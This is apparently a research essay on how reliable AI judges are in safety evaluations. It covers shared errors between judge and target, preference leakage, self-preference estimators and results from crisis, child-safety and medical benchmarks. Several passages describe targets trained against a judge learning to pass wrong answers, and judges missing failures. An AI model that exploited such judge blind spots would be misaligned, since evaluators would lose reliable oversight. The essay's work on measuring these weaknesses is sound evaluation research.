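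The probes did better because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. From outputs to probes, the overlap expected by chance fell from 9.3% to 5.4% of false claims, while the extra overlap from correlation barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. The error correlation was 0.25 for outputs and 0.28 for probes, a difference small enough to be noise. Errors from a second type of probe were clearly more correlated than those from the outputs.

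Choosing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. With the first type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, so a moderate cut in correlation removes few of them, and a less accurate partner can cancel the gain. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an evaluator will learn much more by measuring the overlap for the actual pair than by only checking that the developers differ.

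Measuring the overlap normally requires labelled data, but the researchers found a way to detect part of it without labels. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that such contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. In the remaining cases, at least one model consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which is indistinguishable from a correct answer without labels. The researchers prove that it is impossible to determine from unlabelled verdicts alone how often both models do this. Finding those errors requires an anchor, which is a reference measurement from outside the judges,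 such as human labels or a check run by code.

Changing the type of judge has not helped much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All the judges applied the same rubrics to items that people had already rated. The researchers took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of items (84 per model) and looked at how three language models had judged the same items.

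The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts and the Decider's in 86.5%. If the errors had been independent, the rates would have been about 50% and 48%. These baselines are high because they account for each judge's general habits, such as marking low on a particular criterion. More expensive models from the same three vendors still repeated the wrong answers in 94.8% and 79.8% of their verdicts, respectively.

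Some of these "errors" may be matters of opinion. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges may also have lacked conventions that the raters knew and the rubric left out. In a set of learners' essays, 36.3% of the human labels were in the top two of five levels, compared with at most 4.2% of the ratings from Jev and from each of the three language models. The standard the judges shared was too harsh, which in a safety evaluation would produce false alarms and make the target look worse than it is.

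### When the judge helped to train the target

Shared training is another possible cause of these overlaps. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the Decider's training code used GPT-5.6 Sol to label some of the data, and that a sibling of Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the judges the Decider resembled. A developer can create a much closer link by using the judge, or a relative of it, to write the target's training examples or reward its answers, because the target then learns to produce what that judge scores highly.

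Li and colleagues call the first case preference leakage, in which a judge scores a student model too highly because the judge is related to the student's teacher, the model that wrote its training data. Their leakage score was 23.6% when the judge was the teacher itself, and it falls as the relationship becomes more distant. If two students were evenly matched on average, a score of 23.6% would mean that each won about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other's did.

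The students in these experiments were base models with no earlier instruction training, and each learned from a teacher's answers to 30,000 prompts. The effect varied widely with the teachers compared, from 16% to 28% for pairs that included Gemini 1.5 Flash to almost zero for the pair of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It also depended on the training method. The effect was 5.2% when the student trained on the teacher's choices between two of the student's own answers, and slightly negative when the student was only given a few of the teacher's answers in its prompt. Mixing in other training data reduced the effect in proportion, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

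Hiding the student's identity would not solve this problem, because the judges already did about as well as guessing, or worse, at identifying their students' answers. The teachers had still left recognisable traces, since a small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had a similar effect. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on subjective ones. Judging whether a response is caring or suitably cautious is closer to a subjective question.

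Preference leakage shows that a related judge can favour a target it helped to train. Experiments in which the judge sets the target's training reward show more directly that the judge can also stop catching the target's failures. Wang used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce highly rewarded answers, to train two small models on school mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. When the judge had 3 billion parameters, it went from accepting 57% of the smaller model's test answers to accepting 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

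A stronger judge, with 7 billion parameters, slowed this process but did not stop it. The judge accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers before that model was trained and 47% late in training, although the judge had not changed. The smaller model's test accuracy stayed at 33%.

Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger model then gained 5.4 percentage points in accuracy, which it had not done under any judge. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with correct rewards, so the judge may not be the reason it failed to improve. The judge's growing acceptance of wrong answers is a separate finding that holds for both models.

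This also happened with judges from other developers' model families. A judge unrelated to the target can therefore lose its independence once its verdicts have influenced the target's training. A judge's independence depends on where the target's training rewards came from, as well as on which family each model belongs to.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found the same pattern. Training a 4-billion-parameter model against a judge raised the share of its answers that the judge passed from 71.6% to 93.8%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%, so the judge was accepting more of its wrong answers. When the training rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's pass rate stayed flat and accuracy rose slightly.

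A second judge that took no part in the training can sometimes expose failures that the training judge misses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), all the models trained on rewards from small judges eventually scored very high with those judges. Their scores from a much larger reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, fell as training went on. The drop was steepest for models whose training judge gave its score without reasoning first. The reference judge was also a language model, so this comparison would not have revealed any errors it shared with the training judges.

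### How far this applies to safety evaluations

Most of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, because researchers can count shared errors only if they know which answers are wrong. The correlations may be higher or lower on safety transcripts.

Estimates based on exam questions could overstate how often judge and target miss the same safety failures, because a judge does not always need to know what the target should have known. If a user tells an agent not to delete any files and the agent deletes some, both the instruction and the deletion are in the transcript. A judge that might have made the same mistake can still notice it when reading the transcript. Many safety failures are of this kind.

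For failures that depend on specialist knowledge or a contested norm, the exam results are more relevant and may even understate how often judge and target share errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* used fixed claims, and warns that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's writing. Models also learn safety norms partly from training on human or model preferences, and developers may train on similar ones.

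The closest measurement comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which also tested its three frontier judges on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human safety preferences. The judges matched the human choice only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60, slightly higher than on RewardBench. With so many mismatches, some of the "errors" are probably reasonable disagreements with the labels. Choosing the better of two responses is also a different task from flagging a failure in a single transcript. Still, the result gives no reason to expect judges' errors to be more independent on safety questions than on others.

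There is also some direct evidence of a shared blind spot. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven automated safety judges on Chinese-language responses in *Who Judges the Judges?*. All seven caught a smaller share of the unsafe responses when the prompts used acrostics, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out a message.

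## How to measure whether a judge favours its own model

Self-preference is hard to measure because nobody can observe how a judge would have scored its own outputs if another model had written them. Researchers estimate that score using evidence such as human ratings, other judges' scores or the judge's verdicts on other models' mistakes. Depending on which they use, the same verdicts can make a judge look strongly biased or unbiased.

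### What the raw gap mixes together

The simplest measure is the judge's average score for its own outputs minus its average score for all other outputs. In the story-element test by Chae and colleagues, this gap ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B. Differences in quality are a more likely explanation for both gaps than Kimi favouring itself or Qwen being biased against itself, since weak selections got low scores even from the models that had made them.

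It helps to split an average score into parts:

S(j, m) = μ + a(j) + b(m) + g(j, m)

S(j, m) is the average score that judge j gives model m's outputs, and μ is the average of all scores. a(j) is the judge's leniency, b(m) is the quality of the model's outputs, and g(j, m) is whatever is particular to that judge scoring that model. When j and m are the same model, g(j, m) is the self-preference.

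The raw gap compares two scores from one judge, so the judge's general leniency cancels out but differences in output quality remain. Comparing two judges' scores for the same outputs cancels out quality instead, leaving any difference in leniency. Suppose a judge favours no model but adds half a point to every score. Its own outputs deserve a 7 and other models' deserve a 6, so it gives them 7.5 and 6.5. The raw gap is +1, which is entirely due to quality. An accurate human rater would give the judge's own outputs a 7, so the judge scores them 0.5 higher than the human does, purely because it is lenient.

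A less obvious problem is that question difficulty can look like favouritism. A model tends to give wrong answers to questions it finds hard, and it is also worse at telling good answers from bad ones on those questions. If it guesses when judging them, it will choose its own wrong answer over a right one half the time, even if it has no bias towards its own answers.

### Using reference judges to correct for quality

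One way to remove quality is to ask how often the judge's answers deserve to win. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had three models from other families compare the same pairs of answers as the judge, and treated their combined verdict as the gold standard. Their measure, the DBG score, is

DBG = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold judges' win rate for those answers

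In one comparison, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B's. Llama, judging the same pairs, gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, and the gold judges gave them 54.5%. Measured against the gold judges, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5. Without the gold judges, the two models' results would suggest that Qwen slightly favoured itself.

The formula behind the score shows when it misleads. Chen and colleagues assume that the judge prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the difference in quality, b is the bias, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gold judge prefers it with probability σ(δ), so

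DBG = average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

The same bias has a larger effect on the win rate when the two answers are close in quality. A bias of 0.5 raises the win rate from 50% to 62% if the answers are equally good, but only from 95% to 97% if the judge's own answer is much better (δ = 3). DBG scores are therefore not comparable between judges whose opponents differed in strength relative to the judge.

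A judge can also get a high DBG score because it judges poorly. A judge that picked at random would give itself a win rate of 50%, so if its answers deserved to win only 8% of the time, its DBG score would be 42%. Against Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7% and the 14B version scored 2.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but the 0.5B model could have scored that high by picking at random.

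The correction also depends on how well the gold judges measure quality. On 100 pairs that people also compared, the gold judges' overall win rate was close to the human one (66% against 63%), but they chose the same winner as people only 74% of the time. If all three gold judges like a particular style, that style counts as quality in the DBG score.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) avoids the subtraction by keeping only pairs of similar quality. Two reference models score every answer, and a pair qualifies if its average scores differ by no more than 0.25, one step on the scale. An unbiased judge should have no consistent preference within these pairs. This is a reasonable test of taste, but it excludes the pairs that matter most for safety, where one response is clearly harmful and the other is not.

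### Tasks with checkable answers

Mathematics and programming tasks need no reference judges, because an answer key or a test program can tell which answers are right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers took the pairs with exactly one right answer and calculated two figures:

legitimate self-preference ratio = share of the judge's choices of its own answer in which that answer was right

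harmful self-preference propensity = share of its own wrong answers that the judge chose over the right one

On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 72B had a legitimate ratio of 96.6% and a harmful propensity of 86%. Both can be true because strong models are rarely wrong. Suppose Qwen's answer is the right one in 96 of 100 pairs, and it chooses its own answer in all 96. In the other 4 pairs, it chooses its own answer 86% of the time, or 3.4 times on average. Its own answer is then right in 96 of the 99.4 pairs where it chooses it, or 96.6%.

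The harmful propensity is the relevant figure for safety because it measures how the judge behaves when its own model has failed, but it often depends on very few cases. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the MATH500 test, they had only 20 wrong answers from Qwen2.5 72B. They averaged the judge's probabilities instead of counting its verdicts, and got a harmful propensity of 54%.

A high harmful propensity could also mean that the judge overrates everyone's wrong answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* deals with this for pass-or-fail verdicts, the format closest to most safety evaluations. Its measure is

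HSPP ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own failures ÷ average false-pass rate on unrelated models' failures

A judge's false-pass rate is the share of failures it accepts, or one minus its sensitivity. The self-preference ratio is the judge's false-pass rate for its own model divided by its rate for models outside its family. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Using the rate for other models in the family as the numerator measures family preference instead.

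GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, even though 97% of its verdicts there were accurate. A ratio can become very large when its denominator is tiny. False-pass rates of 10% and 0.5% have the same ratio as 80% and 4%, but the consequences are very different. A report should therefore give both rates.

Problem difficulty may also explain part of the 20. GPT-5 probably fails mostly on hard problems, where bugs are difficult to spot, while weaker models also fail on easy problems, where GPT-5 can see the mistake. The ratio pools all of a model's failures, so it does not compare failures on the same problem.

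### Regression with human scores

Regression can adjust for quality and leniency together. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts. Three trained raters and all nine models then scored the 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as helpfulness and completeness. The researchers fitted this equation (slightly simplified here):

judge's score = a(j) + β(j) × human score + γ(j) if the judge wrote the answer + λ if a relative wrote it + d + error

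As before, a(j) is leniency. The slope β(j) measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human scores, and d adjusts for the quality being scored. Self-preference is γ(j) and family preference is λ. If people scored a judge's own answer and another model's answer both at 0.5, a judge with a slope of 0.8, a self-preference of 0.25 and no leniency would give its own answer 0.65 and the other model's 0.40.

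The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated itself, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 when most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, but similar in size to the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

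The main weakness is noise in the human scores. Agreement between raters averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because almost all the scores were high. Noise in a predictor makes a regression underestimate that predictor's slope. The regression therefore removes too little of the real difference in quality, and for strong models the remainder is counted as self-preference. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the stronger models, so this may have inflated their self-preference estimates.

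It probably does not explain the whole effect. The estimates for these models stayed positive when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from an unrelated model family, and when they dropped the two weakest models. Adjusting for answer length barely changed the estimates.

### Comparing several judges on the same outputs

Other judges can replace human raters if every judge sees the same outputs. In *Who Judges Matters*, one judge from each of four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers from every pair of those families. With 194 prompts, 6 pairs, 2 answer orders and 4 judges, this made 9,312 judgments. The study measures family preference, but the same calculation works for self-preference.

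The support that a judge gives a family is the share of comparisons the family wins, with half a point for a tie or for a winner that changes with the order. One family's win is another's loss, so every judge's support averages 0.5 and no judge can be lenient to everyone. The leniency term disappears:

support = 0.5 + b(m) + g(j, m)

A table with a row for each judge and a column for each model family gives two ways to look for favouritism. The row contrast is a judge's support for its own family minus its average support for the other three families. The column contrast is a family's support from its own judge minus its average support from the other three judges.

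| Family | Support from own judge | Average support from other judges | Row contrast | Part of row contrast due to quality | Column contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.084 | +0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.056 | +0.023 | +0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.057 | −0.026 | +0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | −0.080 | +0.076 |

The row contrast makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge unbiased, while the column contrast makes them look equally biased. The row contrast is misleading because it compares different families' answers, so it rises with the quality of the judge's own family. If that family's quality term is b, the other three average −b/3, because the quality terms b(m) sum to zero across the four families. Subtracting that average from b leaves 4b/3 in the row contrast. The column contrast compares judges on the same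 family's answers, so b cancels.

Qwen's answers were the best of the four, which accounts for more than half of its row contrast. Yi's were the weakest, which hides nearly all of its judge's favouritism. Across the families, the row contrast correlated at 0.95 with a separate estimate of ability, and the column contrast at −0.24.

On average, families got 6.7 percentage points more support from their own judge than from the others. This average is the same whether calculated by rows or columns, because the quality terms cancel. But each comparison judge also favoured its own family, which lowered the support it gave the rest. If all four judges were equally biased, a family's own judge would give it about 5 points more support than a neutral judge would.

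A related judge might also recognise real quality that the others miss. To test this, the researchers added human verdicts on 248 pairs to a regression of support on family membership. The coefficient for sharing a family rose only from 0.370 to 0.382, though the human raters agreed with each other only moderately.

Adjusting for familiarity made more difference, reducing this coefficient in the full data from 0.299 to 0.116, the 61% reduction mentioned earlier. This does not establish a cause, because a coefficient in this kind of regression can change just because another variable is added, and some third factor might make text both predictable and highly rated. An evaluator who wants to know how much a related judge distorts the results should still use the unadjusted 6.7 points. If judges reward familiar text, that is part of the distortion, and it stays in the scores even when the estimate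 is adjusted to exclude it.

### Subtracting leniency from ratings

The column contrast also works for rankings, since every judge assigns the same set of ranks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models each ranked eight anonymous answers to each of 620 medical questions. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed them, and all eight judges favoured themselves.

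Numerical ratings have no fixed total, so leniency stays in the column contrast. This is how the GPT judge Terra could score its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, yet still rank them higher. The solution is to measure the judge's leniency on other models' outputs and subtract it:

self-preference = (judge's score − other judges' score, for its own outputs) − (judge's score − other judges' score, for other models' outputs)

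If Terra had scored the other models' answers one point lower than the other judges did, its self-preference would be −0.75 − (−1.00) = +0.25. The earlier correction to Gemini's premium in Keeman and Keeman's study used the same subtraction.

The second bracket should leave out any score that a comparison judge gave to its own outputs or a relative's. Otherwise, a comparison judge that overrates its own outputs will make the judge under test look harsher than it is, which exaggerates the tested judge's self-preference.

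This subtraction assumes that judges differ only by a constant, an assumption that fails if one of them gives nearly everything the same score. Chae and colleagues found an adjusted average of +0.181 points with all ten judges. It fell to the near-zero figure given earlier only after they dropped two judges whose ratings hardly varied. Such a judge does not mark down its own weak outputs, which the calculation counts as favouritism. Rescaling each judge's scores to the same spread would help, as would fitting a separate slope for each judge.

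An average near zero can also hide biased judges. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them, they found no significant self-preference on average, but the effect differed between judges by around half a point. A developer who relies on one judge therefore needs an estimate of that judge's self-preference.

### Comparing mistakes on the same question

A crossed design cannot separate favouritism from shared error. If the judge and target share a factual error, the related judge will mark the target's wrong answer as correct while unrelated judges reject it. The column contrast, which compares different judges' scores for the same target, will count this difference as favouritism.

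Roytburg and colleagues instead compare a judge's treatment of its own mistakes with its treatment of other models' mistakes. They take a question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's answer, and record the probability that the judge chooses its own. They then replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also lost to the reference, and ask the judge to choose again. For each question,

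Δ = P(judge chooses its own losing answer) − P(judge chooses another model's losing answer)

If several other models lost on that question, the second probability is the average across them. A positive average Δ indicates self-preference, and a paired t-test checks whether that average could be due to chance. Both comparisons use the same question and reference answer, which controls for difficulty.

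Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier studies, including *Beyond the Surface* and the original recognition experiment, with 37,448 pairs in all. On average, the judges' treatment of other models' mistakes accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference the original methods measured. In 44% of the experiments, the remaining effect was zero or negative.

The average hides large differences. It also counts a negative remainder as a reduction of more than 100%, and capping those reductions at 100% would lower the average to about 85%. These are some of the individual results:

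| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own losing answer | Average Δ, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 33.9% | −5.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 21.4% | −3.8 |
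| Qwen2.5 72B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Programming (MBPP+) | 25.8% | +10.3 |

Qwen2.5 0.5B chose its own losing answers half the time and other models' losing answers just as often, which supports the suspicion that its high DBG score came from guessing. Qwen2.5 72B kept a significant bias on all three tasks with checkable answers, and Llama 3.3 70B kept one on exam questions and programming. All three judges tested on translation and truthfulness still showed smaller effects on those tasks. In general, the larger models, which developers are more likely to use as judges, kept more of their measured bias, though they also made fewer mistakes, which left fewer cases to test it on.

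### A judge can pass this test and still miss failures

A judge with a Δ of zero is as likely to choose another model's bad answer as its own, but it may still choose bad answers often. On exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B had a Δ of only 0.3 points but still gave its own losing answers a 35.5% chance of being chosen.

A judge that really does favour its own answers may have the bigger problem of often picking wrong answers, whoever wrote them. When Qwen2.5 72B compared a wrong exam answer with a right one, it gave the wrong answer a 62% chance of winning if the answer was its own and about 43% if it was another model's. Without any self-preference, it would still choose the wrong answer more than four times in ten.

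Subtracting the baseline can also remove errors the two models share, which a safety evaluator most needs to find. When both models give the same wrong answer, as they often did on HELM, the judge may accept the other model's answer for the same reason it accepted its own. The two probabilities then match and the mistake cancels out of Δ, although the judge would still miss it in an evaluation.

When Roytburg and colleagues excluded answers from the judge's own family, the results hardly changed. This is only partly reassuring, because unrelated models share errors too. They also repeated the test using only models that had made the same mistake as the judge. Both answers then reach the same wrong conclusion, so any remaining preference must come from the reasoning, wording or authorship. Averaged over the three tasks with checkable answers, the effect fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5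 72B, rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and stayed near 12 for Qwen2.5 32B. This suggests that the larger judges' preference is not just belief in their own wrong answers. But restricting the comparison to identical mistakes subtracts even more shared error, so the result is a weaker guide to how many failures a judge would miss.

A large Δ suggests that replacing the judge or disguising the target's text could help. If Δ is small but the judge accepts many failures, neither disguising the text nor switching to another judge that misses the same failures will help much.

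### Running the measurement

Whatever the estimator, four decisions determine whether its result means anything.

1. Have every judge score every model's outputs on the same prompts, with the model names hidden. The smallest design that isolates model A's self-preference uses A and an unrelated judge C, both scoring outputs from A and from another unrelated model B. If A and B only judge themselves and each other, the ratings reveal the sum of their self-preferences but not how much belongs to each.

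2. Show each pair in both orders, and report how often the winner changes. If a judge has a stable preference but makes random errors, choosing its preferred answer with probability p each time, the winner changes in 2p(1 − p) of pairs, which is never more than 50%. In *Who Judges Matters*, the Gemma judge changed its choice in 78.8% of pairs, so it must have been following position. Choosing whichever answer came first about 88% of the time would produce that rate. Scoring these pairs as ties cancels the position bias, but also hides any family preference in them.

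3. Calculate the uncertainty by prompt, because verdicts on the same prompt are not independent. The same study had 48 verdicts for each of its 194 prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew whole prompts at random, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4 points for the overall effect. GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench has an interval of 16.6 to 24.6, but this came from resampling individual test verdicts, and the 5,685 tests covered only 177 problems. The true uncertainty is probably larger.

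4. Choose an estimator that suits the data.

| Available data | Estimator | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons or rankings, without labels | Column contrast | Shared error counts as preference |
| Ratings, without labels | Column contrast minus the judge's leniency on other models | Judges may use the scale differently, and shared error still counts as preference |
| Ratings with human scores | Regression with a slope for each judge | Noise in the human scores |
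| Pass-or-fail verdicts with known failures | Difference in false-pass rates on prompts that both models failed | Few matched failures, and shared error may cancel |

For most safety evaluations, I would use the last of these and report the judge's false-pass rate on its own model's failures alongside the difference. The main difficulty is finding enough failures. If the judge passes about 30% of each model's failures, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 18 percentage points with 50 matched prompts and about 6 with 400. Pairing the verdicts by prompt may narrow this somewhat, but an evaluation with a few dozen known failures can detect only a very large self-preference.

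## What the measurements show in safety evaluations

The evidence on whether judges favour their own models in safety evaluations is mixed. Researchers have found almost no effect in a large test of crisis support, a modest effect in child safety, and shifts of several points for a few judges of medical answers. The results vary partly because the judges differ and partly because the studies measured the effect in different ways.

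### Crisis support

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest null result. It tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. Each conversation has its own list of about ten criteria, such as giving the number of a crisis line. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro) decide whether the reply meets each criterion, and the majority verdict counts. A model's score is the share of criteria it meets, weighted by importance. All three judges are also among the 25 models tested.

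Rein and colleagues estimated how lenient each judge was and how good each target's replies were, then measured how far each judge's scores for itself differed from what these estimates predicted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was +0.012 for Claude, −0.009 for Llama and −0.004 for Gemini. These differences were not unusual, since the standard deviation across all pairs of judge and target was 0.016 and the largest difference for a judge scoring another model was 0.058.

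These figures slightly understate any favouritism, because a judge's score for itself is also used to estimate its quality as a target. With three judges and 25 targets, the method records only about 64% of a single judge's extra favour to itself. Claude's +0.012 would therefore become about +0.019, or two points out of 100, which is still small. Differences in leniency were much larger. Llama scored the targets 0.075 above the average of the three judges, and Gemini scored them 0.059 below it. Llama scored its own replies higher than the other judges did, but it was lenient to every target and ranked itself last of the 25.

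Eleven of the targets shared a developer with one of the judges, so Rein and colleagues also checked for family preference. Muse Spark 1.2 was the most suspicious case because it topped the ranking and its developer, Meta, also made Llama, the most lenient judge. The researchers removed the related judge and rescored the target with the other two.

Removing one of the three judges lowers every target's score, because the remaining two must then agree to form a majority. The size of the drop depends on which judge is removed. Among the 14 targets unrelated to any judge, scores fell by 7.6 points out of 100 without Llama, 6.1 without Claude and 2.3 without Gemini. Muse Spark lost 6.9 points without Llama, slightly less than the unrelated targets did, so its top ranking was not due to Llama favouring it. Comparing its loss with the average of the three drops, 5.3 points, would have wrongly suggested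 that Llama favoured it by 1.6 points. None of the 11 targets related to a judge lost over 0.2 points more than the unrelated targets did when that judge was removed.

This is good evidence against a general bias in these three judges, but the scores combine thousands of criteria of seven kinds, so a judge could favour itself on one kind, such as calming the user down, without changing the total much. The test also cannot detect errors that all three judges share, though a comparison with clinicians gives some evidence against such errors. On 75 of the conversations, agreement (kappa) was 0.73 between the panel and individual clinicians, compared with 0.64 between clinicians.

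### Child safety

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau et al., 2026) found a modest effect. Its 500 prompts are written in the voice of either a child who relies emotionally on a chatbot or someone trying to exploit a child. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 score each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (material help with harming a child). The benchmark also tests these three models.

When the researchers simply compared the failure rates that each judge gave each target, they saw no strong sign of favouritism. They then fitted a regression to 7,489 individual verdicts. In simplified form,

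log-odds of a flag = judge's strictness + target's tendency to fail + β if the judge is scoring its own model

The odds that a judge flagged a response were about 30% lower when its own model had written it (the estimate of β was −0.350, and exp(−0.350) is about 0.70). A judge that would flag 30% of comparable responses from another model would therefore flag about 23% of its own, and one that would flag 10% would flag about 7% of its own.

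The reported p-value is 2 in a billion, but its calculation assumes the verdicts are independent, and about 15 verdicts share each prompt. Only three models judged themselves, and β is an average over them, so one strongly biased judge and two fair ones could produce the same estimate. The regression also did not include human labels, so shared error could account for some of the effect.

The effect was too small to explain the main differences between targets. GPT-5.4's tendency to fail was 1.83 higher than Opus's on the same log-odds scale, about five times β.

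Opus's role as a judge could matter more for its own failure rate because of how the benchmark combines the judges' scores. Opus's score has a weight of 0.70, GPT's 0.25 and Gemini's 0.05, and a weighted average of 1.7 or more counts as a failure. If Opus gives a response 2 and the others give it 1, the average is exactly 1.7, so Opus can fail a response alone. If Opus gives it 1, the response can fail only if GPT gives it at least 3. Opus's published failure rate of 7.0% therefore depends mostly on its own verdicts.

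If the average leniency in the regression applied fully to Opus's rate, a neutral judge would have flagged just under 10% of its responses. That rate would be noticeably higher, but still far below GPT-5.4's 58.0%. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights to match human labels as closely as possible. When they recalculated the results without Opus as a judge, it was still one of the safer targets.

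### Why agreement between judges is the wrong test

Some evaluators check for self-preference by seeing whether a second judge agrees with the first. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) did this for a test of mental-health counselling. GPT-4o mini plays a client who tries to draw harmful replies from the target, and also judges those replies. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge the same replies and calculated how often the two judges agreed on whether a reply was harmful.

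The judges agreed on 60.3% of replies from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a relative of the first judge, and on 61.9% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relative of the second. Lee and colleagues expected self-preference to produce higher agreement on GPT-3.5. Because agreement was slightly lower, they concluded that there was no sign of self-preference.

That expectation seems mistaken. If GPT-4o mini excused its relative's failures and Gemini did not, the two would agree less often. More generally, agreement cannot show which judge is more lenient. Let x be the share of replies that only the first judge flags and y the share that only the second judge flags. Then

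agreement = 1 − (x + y)

first judge's flagged rate − second judge's flagged rate = x − y

An agreement of 60.3% means that the two judges disagree on 39.7% of cases. If about 20% of cases are flagged only by the first judge and about 20% only by the second, the judges are equally lenient overall. If the second judge alone flags all 39.7%, the first judge's flag rate is nearly 40 percentage points lower. The agreement is the same in both cases. To test for favouritism, the researchers would need to report the share flagged only by each judge for each target, then compare the gap between those shares for GPT-3.5 with the gap for unrelated targets.

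The two judges disagreed on more than half of the replies from Llama 3.1, yet the headline results, in which 91% to nearly 100% of attacks succeed depending on the target, all rely on GPT-4o mini. The attack also stops as soon as this judge rates a reply 2 out of 5 for severity, which its scale calls "minimal concern", so it tends to collect replies that GPT-4o mini has wrongly flagged. Two human experts reviewed 100 samples and agreed with GPT-4o mini on 87% and 80% of those they gave a clear verdict on. This gives its verdicts some support, but the experts considered most of the samples harmful, so a judge that flagged almost everything would also have agreed with them often.

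*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) made the right comparison but had too little data to estimate the size or direction of any bias. Three models judged attempts to make them comply with harmful requests, and the logs recorded when a model was judging its own conversation. However, there were only five conversations per target, so the result is inconclusive and should not count as another null result.

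### Medical answers

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* includes a test on HealthBench, a benchmark with 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 human-written criteria. Twelve models served as both targets and judges. Because nobody had labelled every verdict, the researchers used the majority vote of five large judges as the reference. For each judge and target, they calculated the difference between the judge's score and the reference score, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all targets to remove its general leniency.

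Across 12 judges, the median shift in a judge's own score from self-preference was about half a point out of 100. The headline finding, that self-preference can shift scores by up to 10 points, is based on one small judge, Gemma 3 4B, which raised its own score by 10.9 points. GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. Shifts for the other ten judges ranged from −2.1 to +2.6, and five of them lowered their own score.

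Gemma 3 4B was also a poor judge, matching the reference on only 71% of criteria. It raised the score of its larger relative Gemma 3 12B by 8.5 points and lowered GPT-5's by 12.5. Some of the shift in its own score may therefore come from a general tendency to underrate strong answers and overrate weak ones.

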